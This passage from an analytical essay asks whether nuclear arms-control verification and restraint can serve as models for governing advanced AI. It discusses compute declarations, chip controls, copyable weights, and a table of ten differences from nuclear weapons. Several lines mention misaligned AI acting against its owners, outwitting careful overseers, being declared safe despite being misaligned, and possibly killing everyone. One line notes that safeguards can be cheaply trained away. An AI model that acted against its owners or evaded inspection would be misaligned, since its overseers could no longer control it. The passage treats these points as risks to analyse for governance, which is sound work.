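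For AI, Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Neither side would have to stop, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. But access good enough to reassure a rival can also expose secrets. Lawfare describes a possible cryptographic solution, which lets one side prove that it ran the right program on its private data while revealing only the result. Daley warns that fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, limiting what inspectors learn leaves more doubt about cheating, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

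Others are more hopeful. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement. In Hatz's summary, Baker argues that verification could become no harder than what states have managed before if they focus on things they can count, such as chips, and prepare the methods early. Panda and McKeon also want the technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states might check a different rule, under which developers widely deploy powerful models only after someone has evaluated their risks to international security.

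Inspections could matter a great deal in a race. In the example based on Tan's model, a developer did better by waiting if its rival was unlikely to deploy, and inspections could show the developer that its rival was also waiting.

But Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Some nuclear treaties depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no similar reason to give its rival a warning. Nuclear treaties also lapse when politics change. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. This was mainly because of the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's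 growing arsenal, rather than a failure of inspection technology.

### Copies, companies and dual use

Klyman and Piliero identify three features of AI that make nuclear methods harder to apply. First, software is easy to copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a country needs reactors and reprocessing plants to make it. But a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. Once a company releases a model openly, it cannot take the model back, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards with a little more training.

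Private companies also do most AI development. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where the American government directed the research and oversaw the safeguards. The report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion. A government that wants to slow AI development therefore has to persuade or compel companies with a lot of money at stake.

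Finally, there is no clear line between peaceful and harmful AI. A country can run a nuclear power plant without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. But the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero are discussing misuse, but misalignment may be even harder to detect, because a terrorist knows what they intend, while a company may sincerely declare a misaligned system safe. Inspectors have no equivalent of neutron measurements to show that the company is wrong.

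Chips are the best remaining target for inspectors because they are physical and few companies can make the most advanced ones. However, Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controlling them does little once a trained model has leaked. A limit on chips would also restrict computing power, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous an AI system is.

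### Ten differences from nuclear weapons

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* lists ten reasons why superintelligent AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. It does not identify which of these differences weaken the inference from nuclear restraint and which only make AI harder to govern. The table sorts all ten into these two groups. A difference also counts as weakening the inference if it makes holding back less likely to be enough.

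| Nuclear weapons, unlike superintelligent AI | Effect on the comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are not smarter than humanity | Weakens the inference | Careful people can still be outwitted |
| Do not copy themselves | AI harder to govern | Copies are hard to find and remove |
| Do not improve themselves | AI harder to govern | An inspection soon goes out of date |
| Would probably leave survivors after a war | Neither | A worse disaster is a stronger reason for care |
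| Do not attract companies that expand them tenfold a year | Weakens the inference | Investors reward speed |
| Rest on well-understood science | Weakens the inference | An uncertain danger is easier to dismiss |
| Do not make their own plans | Weakens the inference | A decision not to attack does not control an AI system |
| Are deadly by general agreement | Weakens the inference | A taboo needs agreement about the harm |
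| Are hard to replicate | AI harder to govern | More people can obtain the technology |
| Are something world leaders work to keep from being used | Weakens the inference | Leaders' fear was a main cause of restraint |

Six of the ten weaken the inference, but they overlap and amount to roughly three objections: an AI system can act against its owners, its danger is uncertain and disputed, and companies profit from building it quickly. A system that is smarter than people is dangerous mainly because it also makes its own plans. Well-understood science, agreement about the harm and leaders' fear of war are also closely connected, since leaders feared nuclear weapons partly because nobody doubted what the weapons would do.

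Some of the contrasts are also too sharp. Castle Bravo showed that the science was less settled than the list implies. Experts on nuclear weapons have held surprising opinions too. In 1981 Kenneth Waltz, a leading scholar of international relations, argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer. The American arsenal grew by roughly 31 percent a year between 1950 and 1967, which is far slower than tenfold but shows that rapid growth alone need not lead to use.

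Only one point on the list could help an optimist, which is that a nuclear war would leave survivors. If misaligned AI would kill everyone, AI developers have more reason to be careful than Kennedy or Khrushchev did, provided they believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede in the supplement that developers might one day be able to choose how an AI system thinks, whereas reactor engineers cannot choose the laws of physics, but they think nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding.
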